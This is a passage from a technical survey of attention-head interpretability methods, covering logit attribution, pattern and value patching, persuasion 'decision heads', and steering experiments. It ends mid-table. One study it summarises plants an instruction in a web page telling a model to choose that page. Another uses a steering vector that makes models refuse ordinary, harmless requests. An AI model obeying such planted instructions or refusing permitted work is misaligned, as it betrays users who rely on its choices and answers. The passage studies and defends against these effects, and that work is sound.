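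The removal tests are harder to interpret once sinks are included. The main comparison never removed sinks. When Cunningham and Cirone allowed their removal, ranking by attention removed the sinks first and the models collapsed at once. They treat this as a failure of attention weights, which rank tokens with no meaning as the most important. But in their test, the best ranking is the one whose top tokens cause the most damage when removed. Attention was the best ranking here, because the model needs sinks even though they contribute little content.

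Sinks also matter when comparing two prompts. If both prompts start with the same special token, its value-output vector is the same in both runs, so its contribution can change only through its attention weight. Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to a sink with a value score of zero and 0.3 to a word with a value score of 4. If the sink's weight falls to 0.4 and the word's rises to 0.6, the head's contribution doubles from 1.2 to 2.4. The increase is entirely a pattern term because the word and its vector are unchanged.

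### Finding the heads that retrieve an answer

A position can also have a large effect despite a small attention weight. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for the heads that find an answer in a long text. An earlier detector by Wu and colleagues counts a head when its most-attended token lies in the relevant passage and is also the token that the model generates. The detector misses a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and raises the logit of "Yuki", the name that answers the question. Its top score for any head was 0.97 on questions whose answers the model can copy from the passage, but 0.03 on questions that require an inference.

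Their alternative, LOCOS, starts from the direct contribution of each position j to the logit of the right token y, leaving normalisation aside:

φⱼ = aⱼ(uⱼ · U_y)

U_y is the column of W_U for y. The head's score compares the relevant passage, n tokens long, with the rest of the N tokens available:

score = Σ_passage φⱼ − n/(N − n) × Σ_elsewhere φⱼ

LOCOS averages this over the steps at which the model generates a correct answer token. In an illustrative example from the paper, a 12-token passage in a 3,000-token text adds 4.7 to the answer's logit. The rest of the text adds 58.3, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, and subtracting this from 4.7 gives a score of about 4.5. More than 90% of the head's contribution comes from outside the passage. A high score therefore means that the passage contributes unusually much for its length, even if the rest of the text contributes more in total. Because LOCOS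 uses one logit instead of a difference between logits, a head can also score well by raising the right answer and competing tokens equally.

LOCOS reduces to attention-only scoring if uⱼ · U_y has the same value c at every position. The score is then c times the difference between the attention to the passage and the rescaled attention elsewhere. This case is odd because the head's attention pattern has no direct effect on the answer. The two methods may still rank heads differently, because c can differ between heads.

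Literal copying is a more realistic case of agreement. Suppose a copying head concentrates its attention on one position and raises only the logit of the token there. If the answer appears only in the passage, LOCOS is positive exactly when Wu and colleagues' detector credits the head.

To test the selected heads, Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query with an average query. They left the values and the output matrix unchanged, so the heads still wrote to the residual stream, but where they attended no longer depended on the question. (The implementation appendix instead describes setting the queries to zero, which would also have this effect.) The paper calls this intervention removing the heads, but it directly disrupts only their attention patterns. LOCOS selects heads for what they write, and the test shows that these heads also need to attend to the right places.

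On 800 questions requiring an inference, disabling 50 heads in Qwen3-8B gave these results, where ROUGE-L measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one:

| How the 50 heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Wu and colleagues' detector | 0.292 |
| LOCOS with attention weights in place of φⱼ | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. When LOCOS uses attention weights alone, it keeps about half of its advantage over the earlier detector, so that half comes from comparing the passage with its surroundings rather than from the value-output vectors.

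Disabling the heads ranked highest by the full LOCOS score did more damage than disabling those ranked highest by its attention-only version in three of six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families, and about as much in two. The attention-only version was better in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling its top 20 heads reduced ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Correcting LOCOS for later layers with a learned linear map closed much of this gap when 50 heads were disabled but made the first few selections worse.

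The heads seem specific to retrieval. Disabling them left arithmetic and the recall of well-known facts near normal. Disabling the heads with the most negative scores, whose contributions to the answer come mainly from outside the passage, barely affected retrieval. Results on other long-text tasks were mixed. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs fell from 0.55 to 0.08, but LOCOS heads were the most damaging choice in only six of the twelve combinations of model and task.

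LOCOS is less reliable for individual heads. Gema and colleagues also patched heads one at a time, from a run with the passage into a run without it or with it scrambled. The ten heads with the largest effects included only two of LOCOS's top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Some of the heads that LOCOS ranked highly in Gemma-3-12B were in the first layer and were not identified by patching. Other heads may compensate when one is missing, or later layers may cancel the output of these early heads.

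### When later heads erase an earlier output

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of such cancellation in GELU-4L, a model with four layers. They tracked how much of a head's output w remained in the residual stream x at later points:

projection ratio = (x · w) / ‖w‖²

For head 2 of layer 0, the ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed there through layer 1. It fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the early head's output. One possible reason is that the residual stream has limited room, and removing information that later layers don't need frees some of it.

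To test whether the layer-2 heads were responding to the early head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the early head's output from the input to the layer-2 heads' values, without changing their attention patterns. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so the erasure works through the later heads' values.

This can make a direct contribution misleading. Suppose an early head directly contributes 2.0 to a logit difference and later heads subtract 1.8 in response. Removing the early head changes the logit difference by only 0.2, because the later heads then stop subtracting the 1.8. In GELU-4L, the part of the layer-2 heads' contributions that depended on the early head offset an average of 61% of the early head's apparent contribution.

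Janiak and colleagues also built four prompts where the direct contribution is misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the early head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers fed the head unrelated text, its contribution stayed about the same, so it could not have been responding to the sentence. The same replacement greatly changed the contributions of four other heads with large direct effects. The study covers one head in one small model, and the researchers chose the prompts to expose the problem. They recommend checking direct contributions with activation patching and on varied prompts.

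None of the three scores accounts for erasure, because each is calculated only from the head's own weights and vectors. The problem is probably smaller for late heads, which have fewer layers after them. Comparing two runs also helps if the erased output is the same in both, as it nearly was on the cupboard prompt, because it then cancels out of the change. If the output differs between the runs and later heads erase it in each, the direct scores will still include a change that hardly affects the prediction.

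## Swapping the pattern or the values of a single head

To test the effect of changing only a head's attention pattern or only its values, one can give the head the pattern from one prompt and the values from another, run the rest of the model, and look at the answer. Scores computed from a recorded run can't show how later layers would have responded to such a change.

### Four runs

The experiment needs two prompts, an old prompt and a new prompt, that differ in one detail and lead to different answers. They should preferably have the same number of tokens so that positions line up.

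1. Run the model on each prompt and save the head's attention pattern and value vectors.
2. Run the old prompt again. At the head, compute the weighted sum of values from a saved pattern and a saved set of values, and use it in place of the head's own.
3. Let the later layers run normally and record the logit difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all four combinations of old or new pattern with old or new values.

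With the old pattern and old values, nothing has changed, so the run should reproduce the original answer. This is a useful check on the code. With both new, the experiment is ordinary patching of the head's whole output. The other two runs are pattern-only and value-only patching. If Y(pattern, values) is the logit difference, then

pattern effect = Y(new, old) − Y(old, old)

value effect = Y(old, new) − Y(old, old)

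interaction = Y(new, new) − Y(new, old) − Y(old, new) + Y(old, old)

The invented three-position head from the algebra above makes these contributions:

| Pattern | Values | Head's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| old | old | 1.05 |
| new | old | −0.35 |
| old | new | 1.14 |
| new | new | −0.46 |

The pattern effect is −1.40, the value effect is +0.09 and the interaction is −0.20, the same as the three terms calculated earlier. In a real model, Y also includes later layers' responses to the head's output, so the measured effects can differ from these terms.

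The experimenter also has to choose which positions to swap the pattern at. Replacing it only at the last position tests what the head does where the model produces its answer. Replacing it at every position also captures the effect of anything the head writes at earlier positions that other heads then read.

### Restoring an answer and breaking one

The same experiment can start from the new prompt, but the interaction changes the figures. Restoring the old pattern then raises the invented head's contribution by 1.60 instead of 1.40.

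The rest of the model can also make the results of the two swap directions differ. As Nanda explains, moving an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether that activation is sufficient for the right answer, while moving one the other way tests whether the original activation was necessary. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, restoring one recovers the answer, but breaking one has no effect. If the model needs both heads, it loses the answer when one is broken, and restoring only one doesn't recover it. A pattern swap can therefore have a large effect in one direction and none in the other, even if the experiment has no errors.

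The two directions of a swap sometimes give similar results. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, some B and some C, and measured how the proportion affected the model's preference between two arbitrary answer words. They then replaced the outputs of selected heads with averages from prompts with the opposite proportion. The share of the effect this reproduced differed between the two directions by at most about 0.05 in each of four ways of ordering the symbols.

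The scale used to measure a patch's effect also matters. Researchers often report how much of the gap between the two runs a patch closes. If the logit difference is +3 in one run and −3 in the other, an intervention that only destroys the information and leaves the difference at zero closes half the gap. Nanda warns about this for prompts that mirror each other. Two swaps whose effects add up in logits can also appear to interact when the result is a probability. With two possible answers, raising the logit difference from −2 to 0 adds 38 percentage points to the probability, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 10.

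### The indirect-object task

A well-known early use of separate swaps involves a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small. After "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object. They traced this ability to 26 heads in seven classes. Early heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. Middle heads carry this information to the last position, where it makes heads called name movers attend less to "John". These heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it.

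In *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, Nanda set out to recover the outline of this mechanism quickly with general-purpose methods. The demonstration uses eight prompts. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the right answer and changes the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.55. He inserted activations from the original run into the altered run, one head at a time. He patched each head's whole output, then only its values, then only its pattern.

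| Heads | Factor that mattered |
|---|---|
| Early: L3H0, L5H5, L6H9 | pattern |
| Middle: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | values |
| Late: L9H9, L10H7, L11H10 | pattern |

In both prompts, the middle heads attend from the last position to the second mention of a name. The position they attend to stays the same but its content changes, so the values matter. The late heads attend to the names in the first clause and switch from one name to the other between prompts.

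For the late heads, the choice of prompts largely guaranteed this result. Everything before the second mention is identical in the two prompts, so the value vectors at the first "John" and the first "Mary" are also identical. Swapping them changes nothing, no matter how much a name mover's output depends on them. Testing those values would require a different pair of prompts, such as a pair whose first clauses contain different names.

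In the demonstration, the effects of swapping each head's values and swapping its pattern also add up to roughly the effect of swapping its whole output, so the interactions are small. This too is expected for heads in which only one factor changes much. The evidence is eight prompts and a set of scatter plots, and the tutorial presents it as a quick exploration that agrees with Wang and colleagues' more thorough work.

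### Heads that share keys and values

In GPT-2, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models save memory by letting several heads share keys and values, a design called grouped-query attention. According to Wessel, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B have 32 heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Gemma 2-2B has eight heads and four sets.

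Each head in a group still has its own queries, and therefore its own attention pattern, as well as its own output matrix. One head's pattern can still be swapped on its own, but swapping the stored values at a position changes them for every head in the group. In Llama, this value-only patch would affect four heads and a pattern-only patch just one, so the values could look more important than they are.

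The remedy is to use the swapped values only in the weighted sum of the head under study. TransformerLens makes this easy by giving each head its own copy of the shared weights. Swapped keys should also be limited to that head. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, recomputes one head's attention scores from that head's own query and the other run's keys, taken from the set the head reads. The remaining heads keep their original scores. This key patch tests less than a full pattern swap because the query doesn't change.

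### How a persuasive passage changes an answer

*HOW LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent use of pattern-only patching, studies why models abandon correct answers. It uses 489 four-option factual questions from the NQ2 benchmark. Each question has a clean prompt, in which the user has no preferred answer, and a persuasive prompt, in which the user argues for a particular wrong option with an appeal to logic, credibility or emotion. The same options follow in the same order in both prompts. When a model had answered the clean prompt correctly, an appeal led to a wrong answer 34% of the time in Gemma-3 12B, 47% in Llama-3 8B, 54% in Qwen3 4B and 63% in OLMo-2 7B.

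In a second task, the model chooses the best of four web pages for a search query. The task is called GEO, after "generative engine optimization", which means writing web pages so that AI search tools favour them. In the altered prompt, one page ends with an instruction to choose that page. The task has no correct answer, so the reference is the model's choice without the instruction.

For patching, Sun and colleagues kept only pairs in which the appeal or instruction changed the answer and the chosen option led by at least ten percentage points in both runs. The results therefore cover only successful persuasion of fairly confident models. The researchers replaced each head's output at the last position of the persuaded run with its output from the clean run, then measured the probability of the correct option. In Llama, patching head 24 of layer 17 (L17H24) raised this probability by 47.28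 percentage points, while patching the next best head raised it by 12.00. One head also stood out in each of Gemma and OLMo, and two did in Qwen. Sun and colleagues call these decision heads.

Three dimensions account for 84.54% of the variance in L17H24's output. In these dimensions, the outputs form four clusters, one per option, roughly at the corners of a triangular pyramid. Successful persuasion moves the output from the correct option's corner to the corner of the option the user argued for. Patching only these three dimensions recovered slightly more than patching the whole output, and patching the remaining dimensions recovered nothing.

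The head attends mainly to the line break at the end of each option. Representations of the options already form four clusters before the head reads them, and its OV map keeps those clusters separate. When Sun and colleagues passed the average representation of an option through the map, the result had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the head's output for that option. So the head copies whichever option it attends to. If that is all it does, restoring its attention should work nearly as well as restoring its whole output.

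The table shows how many percentage points each patch added to the probability of the reference answer. The last two columns come from a further test, in which the appeals describe the wrong answer indirectly (Herodotus becomes "the Father of History").

| Head | NQ2, pattern | NQ2, output | GEO, pattern | GEO, output | Reworded, pattern | Reworded, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 L17H24 | 42.10 | 47.28 | 31.91 | 32.19 | 51.16 | 55.42 |
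| Gemma-3 L29H11 | 56.87 | 65.72 | 22.91 | 27.57 | 64.94 | 71.72 |
| OLMo-2 L18H19 | 27.05 | 36.42 | 21.31 | 21.17 | 31.23 | 39.20 |
| Qwen3 L24H29 | 19.93 | 28.00 | 13.43 | 13.85 | 26.81 | 34.71 |
| Qwen3 L24H31 | 28.16 | 36.01 | 10.48 | 10.27 | 28.58 | 34.23 |

The samples differ between models because each was persuaded on different questions. On NQ2, the pattern figures come from 277 pairs for Llama, 142 for Gemma, 483 for OLMo and 373 for Qwen. Gemma's pairs cover only 40 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for its 56.87 runs from 43 to 71. Qwen's output figures for NQ2 and GEO come from a separate run that rechecked which pairs qualified, so they may not cover the same pairs as its pattern figures. The reworded test is the cleanest comparison because it applied both patches to the same pairs.

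On NQ2, restoring the pattern gives between 71% and 89% of the gain from restoring the whole output. The rest may not come from the values, because the NQ2 patch replaced attention weights only within the list of options and left any change in attention to the appeal itself in place. The reworded test was stricter because it kept the total attention on the list constant and changed only how the head divided it among the options. On GEO, where the patch also covered the web pages, the gap almost disappears except in Gemma. This suggests that the gap on NQ2 may come from the patch's narrower coverage, although GEO is also a different task.

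The two Qwen heads show why changes in probability can be hard to interpret. Restoring their outputs separately adds 28.00 and 36.01 points, while restoring both together adds 79.69, well above the sum of 64.01. The heads may depend on each other, or each may move the logits part of the way towards a change of answer that requires both.

Decision heads also affect answers outside persuasion. Sun and colleagues tested questions that can be answered only when the prompt includes another piece of evidence. They took a head's output from the run with the evidence and inserted it into the run without it. L17H24 and Gemma's L29H11 again had the largest effect of any head in their models, and each switched the answer to the one supported by the evidence in nearly half of the pairs. In OLMo, the most influential head on this task was a neighbour of the decision head, and restoring its attention within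 the list gave only 59% of the gain from restoring its output.

### The routing feature and the value control

To find out what redirects the decision heads, Sun and colleagues approximated each head's query-key computation with one direction for the query and one for the keys. The score for a position is then roughly

score ≈ (query component) × (constant) × (key component)

The query component was positive on every prompt they evaluated, so the option with the largest key component should get the most attention. They call this component the option-routing feature. The approximation is good but incomplete. On held-out prompts, its top three positions overlap with the real head's top three by 64% to 83%, depending on the head and task.

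They then tested the feature by steering. They removed it from all of a decision head's keys and added eight standard deviations of it at the line break of one option. Qwen's two heads share keys, so the researchers gave each head its own copy. Each option was the target in turn, so if steering had no effect, the model would choose the target 25% of the time. On NQ2, Llama chose it 56% of the time, Gemma 76%, OLMo 88% and Qwen 90%.

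As a control, Sun and colleagues steered the values at the same line break and kept the attention weights fixed. The models chose the target exactly 25% of the time, and no answer switched to the target in any model on either task. This result shows that the feature works by changing where the head attends.

The steering result is weak evidence about the values in general. The fit selected this direction for its effect on attention scores, so a different change to the values might matter a great deal. The steering was also applied at the target option, which often gets little attention. If its attention weight is 0.02, even a large change in its value vector barely changes the head's output.

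The feature depends on the appeal. To show this, Sun and colleagues replaced the name of the wrong answer in the appeal with a phrase such as "a person", and kept cases where the model then answered correctly. Inserting attention outputs from the original persuasive run at the option tokens, several layers before the decision heads, brought persuasion back. Freezing the decision heads' patterns suppressed much of this effect, and copying only the resulting patterns into an otherwise unchanged run reproduced much of it. The copying test breaks a correct answer by changing only the patterns, which complements the restoring patches in the table.

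Finally, they trained a small correction to the decision heads' keys. If h is the vector from which the head computes a key, the corrected key is

W_K h + B(Aᵀh)

Aᵀ extracts two numbers from h, and B turns them into a correction to the key. The correction has rank 2, so it can depend on only two directions of h, and it applies only when the last position attends. The model's own weights don't change.

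| Model | Accuracy under persuasion | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.70% | 75.13% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 67.61% | 79.91% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 48.81% | 90.08% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.38% | 75.13% |

The corrected models kept at least 95% of the original models' correct answers to clean questions. Reversing the sign of the correction lowered accuracy under persuasion by 31 to 42 points, and a correction trained on random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. A correction trained on two kinds of appeal also helped against the third. On GEO, the correction made the models choose the planted page much less often, but it also changed 18% to 32% of their choices when no page contained an instruction.

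This shows that adjusting the keys of one or two heads is enough to resist persuasion. Persuasion may still act through other parts of the model, since training could produce a useful adjustment to the keys whatever caused the error. The natural comparison is a correction of the same size to the values. Sun and colleagues describe such a variant but give no result for it.

### Compensation by later heads

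A swap can look unimportant because later heads compensate for it, which is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues named one form of self-repair the Hydra effect. In GPT-2 Small, backup and suppressing heads compensate when a name mover is missing, and Nanda attributes this compensation to changes in their attention patterns.

Self-repair can distort the comparison between pattern and value swaps. Suppose a pattern swap directly lowers the logit difference by 2.0 and a backup head responds by restoring 1.2, leaving a measured drop of 0.8. A value swap that directly lowers the difference by 1.0 without triggering the backup will then appear more important.

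Zeroing a head is the intervention most likely to make later heads compensate. A swap inserts activations from real prompts, so it may preserve whatever signal keeps later heads from compensating when the earlier one is working. Nanda notes that this depends on luck. It is safer to record both the head's direct contribution and the final logit difference in each of the four runs. If a swap has a large direct effect but a small total effect, later layers are compensating. Patching several heads together can also expose a shared function, and freezing later attention patterns removes one route for compensation.

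Nanda thinks GPT-2 has backup heads because it was probably trained with attention dropout, which randomly deletes attention weights and so makes backups useful. Most newer models are trained without it. He says researchers still see some redundancy in them, but less than in GPT-2.

### States that no prompt produces

Pattern-only and value-only patching both give a head a combination of pattern and values that neither prompt would produce, and perhaps no prompt would. The later layers were not trained on such combinations, so their response may be weak evidence about normal behaviour.

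The problem is worst when positions in the two prompts don't correspond. Suppose one prompt begins "John and Mary" and the other "Mary and John", and "Mary" is the right answer in both. In each prompt, a name mover head gives 0.8 of its attention to "Mary", which has a value score of +3, and 0.1 to "John", which has a value score of −3, so it contributes 2.1. Combining the pattern from one prompt with the values from the other puts 0.8 on "John", and the contribution becomes −2.1. The pattern effect and the value effect are both −4.2, and an interaction of +8.4 cancels them. Both factors look decisive even though the head contributes the same amount in both prompts. Matching positions by name instead of by place reduces both effects and the interaction to zero.

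One reply is that a mixed state is what "only the pattern changed" means, so any causal test of that claim has to create one. The head's output is also still a weighted average of value vectors that the model produced, so it stays within the range of those vectors. This disturbs the model much less than zeroing the head or adding noise.

The mismatch matters more in some cases than in others. In the persuasion study, the mixed head attends as if the routing feature favoured the correct option, while its values come from a run where the feature favours the wrong one. Steering the feature in the values switched no answers to the target, so this mismatch is probably harmless. A more direct check would be to compare the mixed output with the decision heads' normal outputs, which lie near four corners. A mixed output far from all four would be suspect.

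### The missing value-only patch

Sun and colleagues report three of the four runs for their decision heads: the persuaded run, the run with the clean pattern, and the run with the whole clean output. The fourth run, which would keep the persuaded pattern and insert the clean values, is needed to separate the value effect from the interaction.

For L17H24 on NQ2, the gap between the pattern patch and the output patch is 5.18 percentage points. If patching in the clean values alone added about 5 points, the effects of the pattern and the values would be additive. If it added nothing, the gap would come from their interaction or from attention outside the list of options. If it added 30 points, either the pattern or the values could largely restore the answer without the other, and "attention rerouting" would describe only one of the two ways to restore it.

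The second result seems the most likely, because under persuasion the head attends to the wrong option, and the clean value vector there still identifies that option. It isn't guaranteed, though, because the appeal comes before the options and can change their value vectors. In the indirect-object task, the value vectors at the first-clause names can't change this way, because those names precede the only word that differs. The patch would be easy to run, because the option lists match token for token even when the appeals differ in length.

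## Freezing patterns or values throughout a model

Swapping one head's pattern or values still lets the patterns and values of every other head change in response. Holding every head's pattern fixed at once shows how much of a change in the prediction depends on attention patterns anywhere in the model.

Freezing attention patterns requires a reference run and an altered run on the same tokens. The altered run might use the same model with a vector added to its residual stream. In the altered run, each head uses the attention weights saved from the reference run instead of the ones it computes, and the model recomputes everything else. Freezing values means that each head computes its own attention weights but applies them to the value vectors saved from the reference run.

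Freezing all patterns still lets a change move between positions, but only in the proportions set by the reference run. If all values are frozen instead, heads can shift their attention but can only read values from the reference run. Freezing both makes the output of every attention layer identical to the reference, so a change at an earlier position can't reach the last position. A change at the last position itself can still affect the prediction through the residual stream and the MLP layers there.

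### Why the two losses need not add up to 100%

Many paths through a model depend on both attention patterns and values. For example, an early head may shift its attention and so write new information at a middle position. A later head may then carry that information to the last position as part of a value vector. Freezing patterns breaks this path at the early head, and freezing values breaks it at the later one.

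Suppose a change raises a logit difference by 4, of which 1 comes through patterns alone, 1 through values alone and 2 through paths that involve both. Freezing either the patterns or the values removes 3 of the 4, or 75%. The two losses add up to 150% because both include the 2 from the mixed paths.

The sum can also fall short of 100%, because neither freeze removes an effect that travels only through the residual stream and MLP layers, or one that patterns and values can each produce without the other.

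Scoring answers as yes or no distorts the losses further. Suppose steering raises the logit difference between refusing and answering by 3 through patterns and by 3 through values, and the model refuses when the difference is positive. If the difference is −2 before steering, freezing either factor leaves it at +1, so the model still refuses and both losses are zero. If it is −5 before steering, steering raises it to +1 and freezing either factor leaves it at −2, so both losses are 100%, even though patterns and values contribute the same amounts in both cases.

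### A chain that alternates between queries and values

Mixed paths are common enough that Oh and Demberg (2026) found a chain of them in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. They gave models prompts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Within the same prompt, they then swapped the items in boxes R and S and asked what Box R contains, so the correct answer is "sock".

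They used path patching, which replaces only what one head contributes to a later head's input. They patched the later head's value and query inputs separately. Changing the value input tests whether the later head passes on what the earlier head wrote, while changing the query input tests whether the earlier head influences where the later head attends.

In Gemma 2 9B, this gave four groups of heads:

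- Swap heads carry information about the swap and shape the queries of the position heads.
- Position heads attend to the appropriate earlier box and write what they find.
- Pointer heads pick that up through their values, and their output shapes the queries of the answer heads.
- Answer heads attend to "sock" and raise its logit.

These groups contain 38 of the model's 672 heads. When the outputs of all other heads were replaced by averages, the model still chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of the same size. Freezing all patterns, or all values, to those from a run with different box contents should break this chain, so each loss could be close to 100%, though Oh and Demberg did not try this.

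They swapped each group's patterns at the final colon for those from a second prompt. When the second prompt listed the boxes in a different order, its answer was in a different place. Swapping in the pointer heads' patterns then raised the logit of "rabbit", the word at that place in the original prompt, by 6.79. When the second prompt kept the order but used other objects, the swap raised the logit of the second prompt's answer, "egg", by only 0.26. The pointer heads' patterns therefore select a place without transferring the object found there in the second prompt. The pointer heads had a similar role in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, but not in Llama 3.2 3B.

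### Steering a model to decline harmless requests

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) provides the clearest case in which values dominate. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. The paper's vector was the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Adding it at one middle layer, at every position of the prompt and reply, made the models start declining ordinary requests.

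The test used 100 harmless requests. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The models answered at least 99% of such requests without the vector and at most 3% with it.

To freeze the patterns, Cheng and colleagues ran the model twice for every token of the reply. They first ran it on the text so far without the vector and saved all attention weights. They then ran it with the vector, inserted the saved weights in every layer, and took the most likely next token. They froze the values the same way.

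| Share of harmless requests answered | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector added | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Vector added, all patterns frozen | 3% | 14% | 7% |
| Vector added, all values frozen | 57% | 99% | 49% |
| Vector kept out of the heads' value inputs | 35% | 89% | 19% |
| Vector kept out of the MLP inputs | 29% | 53% | 62% |

Freezing the patterns weakened the effect by 3, 11 and 5 percentage points, while freezing the values weakened it by 57, 96 and 47. The vector changes the share of answered requests by 97 to 99 points, so these figures are also close to percentages of the whole effect.

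The two losses add up to 60 in Gemma, 107 in Llama and 52 in Qwen. In Gemma and Qwen, much of the effect therefore survives either freeze. Some of it probably runs through the MLP layers, since keeping the vector out of their inputs restored 29 points in Gemma and 60 in Qwen. In Llama, the total exceeds 100, so some refusals must require changes to both patterns and values.

The ranking of values above patterns is more certain than the sizes of their effects. The steered models refuse almost everything, perhaps by a wide margin, so freezing the patterns could remove much of the logit difference without changing many replies. The test probably also depends mostly on the first few words, because even an unsteered model is likely to continue a refusal that has already begun. The same limitations apply to freezing the values, which still restores about half of the answers or more. The experiment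 covers one behaviour and one steering layer per model.

### Steering value vectors

Cheng and colleagues also separated what each head takes directly from the steering vector. Write hⱼ for the residual stream at position j before steering, s for the steering vector and α for its strength. The three models use RMSNorm, which divides the steered vector by its root mean square rⱼ and multiplies it entry by entry (⊙) by learned numbers γ. The head's output is then

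output = Σⱼ aⱼ(hⱼ ⊙ γ)W_OV / rⱼ + α(Σⱼ aⱼ/rⱼ) · svv

svv = (s ⊙ γ)W_OV

The head's steering value vector, svv, depends only on s and the model's weights, so its direction is the same on every prompt and the text affects only its multiplier. If rⱼ had the same value r at every position, the multiplier would be α/r under any attention pattern, because the attention weights sum to one.

Multiplying a steering value vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it promotes. Cheng and colleagues trained a steering vector on sample replies. For head 1 of layer 16 in Gemma, the resulting steering value vector promotes tokens such as "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". The trained vector's own top tokens are fragments such as "httphttps", so the head's OV map brings out a meaning that the vector doesn't show by itself. Cheng and colleagues selected the displayed words from the top 20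 in each list.

Subtracting the normalised steering vector from the input to every head's values removes the steering value vectors but keeps indirect changes, such as those steered MLP layers make to the input of later heads. This restored 35, 86 and 17 percentage points of the answers, compared with 57, 96 and 47 when the values were frozen entirely. The steering vector's direct effect on the values accounts for most of the loss in Gemma and Llama, but only about a third in Qwen.

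### Why one vector at every position may favour values

The attention formula suggests an explanation for this result, though Cheng and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Leaving normalisation aside, adding the same vector at every position adds a fixed vector δq to the query, δk to every key and δv to every value. Before scaling, the new attention score for position j is

(q + δq) · (kⱼ + δk) = q · kⱼ + δq · kⱼ + q · δk + δq · δk

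The last two terms are the same for every position, so the softmax cancels them. Only δq · kⱼ can change the pattern, and only to the extent that it differs between keys. Because the value shift is the same at every position, it is added to the head's output in full.

*DISCO* (2025) proves that adding the same vector to all of a head's keys leaves its attention unchanged. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) proves two related results for image models. If an image token attends only to text tokens and its query stays the same, adding one vector to all the text keys doesn't affect the token's output, but adding one vector to all the text values changes the output by that same vector.

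In the models that Cheng and colleagues steered, the cancellation is only approximate because normalisation scales the added vector differently at each position. These models also encode position by rotating queries and keys, so shifting every key by the same vector can favour some distances between tokens over others.

The term δq · kⱼ can also be large. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied steering that adds a vector only to the queries, which can change a head's output only by redirecting its attention. The steering worked, but its effect on truthfulness largely disappeared when they removed from the vector the directions along which keys vary most, which together account for 20% of the variance.

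Values also dominate in a second case, which involves a vector trained to improve mathematical reasoning. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) adds the vector to Qwen2.5-Math-7B just before the last layer. Keeping it out of that layer's attention removes part of the accuracy gain, and adding it only to the values of a single head restores what was lost. However, with only one layer left, any change the vector makes to attention patterns can have little effect through later heads.

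The cancellation argument does not apply when the intervention changes each position differently. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) steered Ouro-2.6B, a model that passes its input through the same layers four times. The task was to name who holds a letter after eight transfers described in the prompt. They trained a linear map and applied it to the residual stream at every position before each of the last three passes. Unlike adding a fixed vector, the map multiplies each position's vector by a matrix, so the shift varies between positions.

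Ouro answered 251 of 256 questions correctly with the map and none without it. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads from steered runs into unsteered ones gave 248 correct answers, while copying only the values gave none. Patterns alone produced a smaller share of the improvement in small models that Wu and colleagues trained to follow paths through graphs. Steered patterns raised accuracy from 39% to 62% in those models, while full steering raised it to nearly 100%.

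### Detecting a concept injected at one position

Zou and colleagues, whose split of a head's output is described in the section on algebra, use prompts that list ten labelled words. In some runs they add a concept vector to the residual stream at only one of these words, and in others they change nothing. The model must name the label of the affected word or answer "none". The text is the same whether or not they add a vector, so only the model's internal state can reveal the answer.

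The researchers kept the concepts each model located best and tested them with new word lists. Averaged over six kinds of labels, Qwen3-4B named the right position 54% of the time, LLaMA-3.1-8B 44% and Gemma-3-12B 66%. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10% accuracy, and random vectors of the same length gave 7% or less.

The two groups of heads that matter most are gate heads and router heads. Gate heads, in the middle layers, influence whether the model reports any position. When Zou and colleagues replaced the outputs of 32 gate heads with those from a run without an injection, the share of "none" answers rose from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in LLaMA and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. Router heads, one or two in a later layer, help determine which position the model names.

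For the gate heads, Zou and colleagues applied their two-term split to the change in output at the last position, with the injected run as the new one:

change in output = Σⱼ a′ⱼΔuⱼ + Σⱼ Δaⱼuⱼ

The first sum, the researchers' value term, includes the interaction. The researchers subtracted one or both terms from the outputs of 32 gate heads and let the later layers run normally. The table shows how often the models then output the right position.

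| Model | Nothing removed | Pattern term removed | Value term removed | Both removed |
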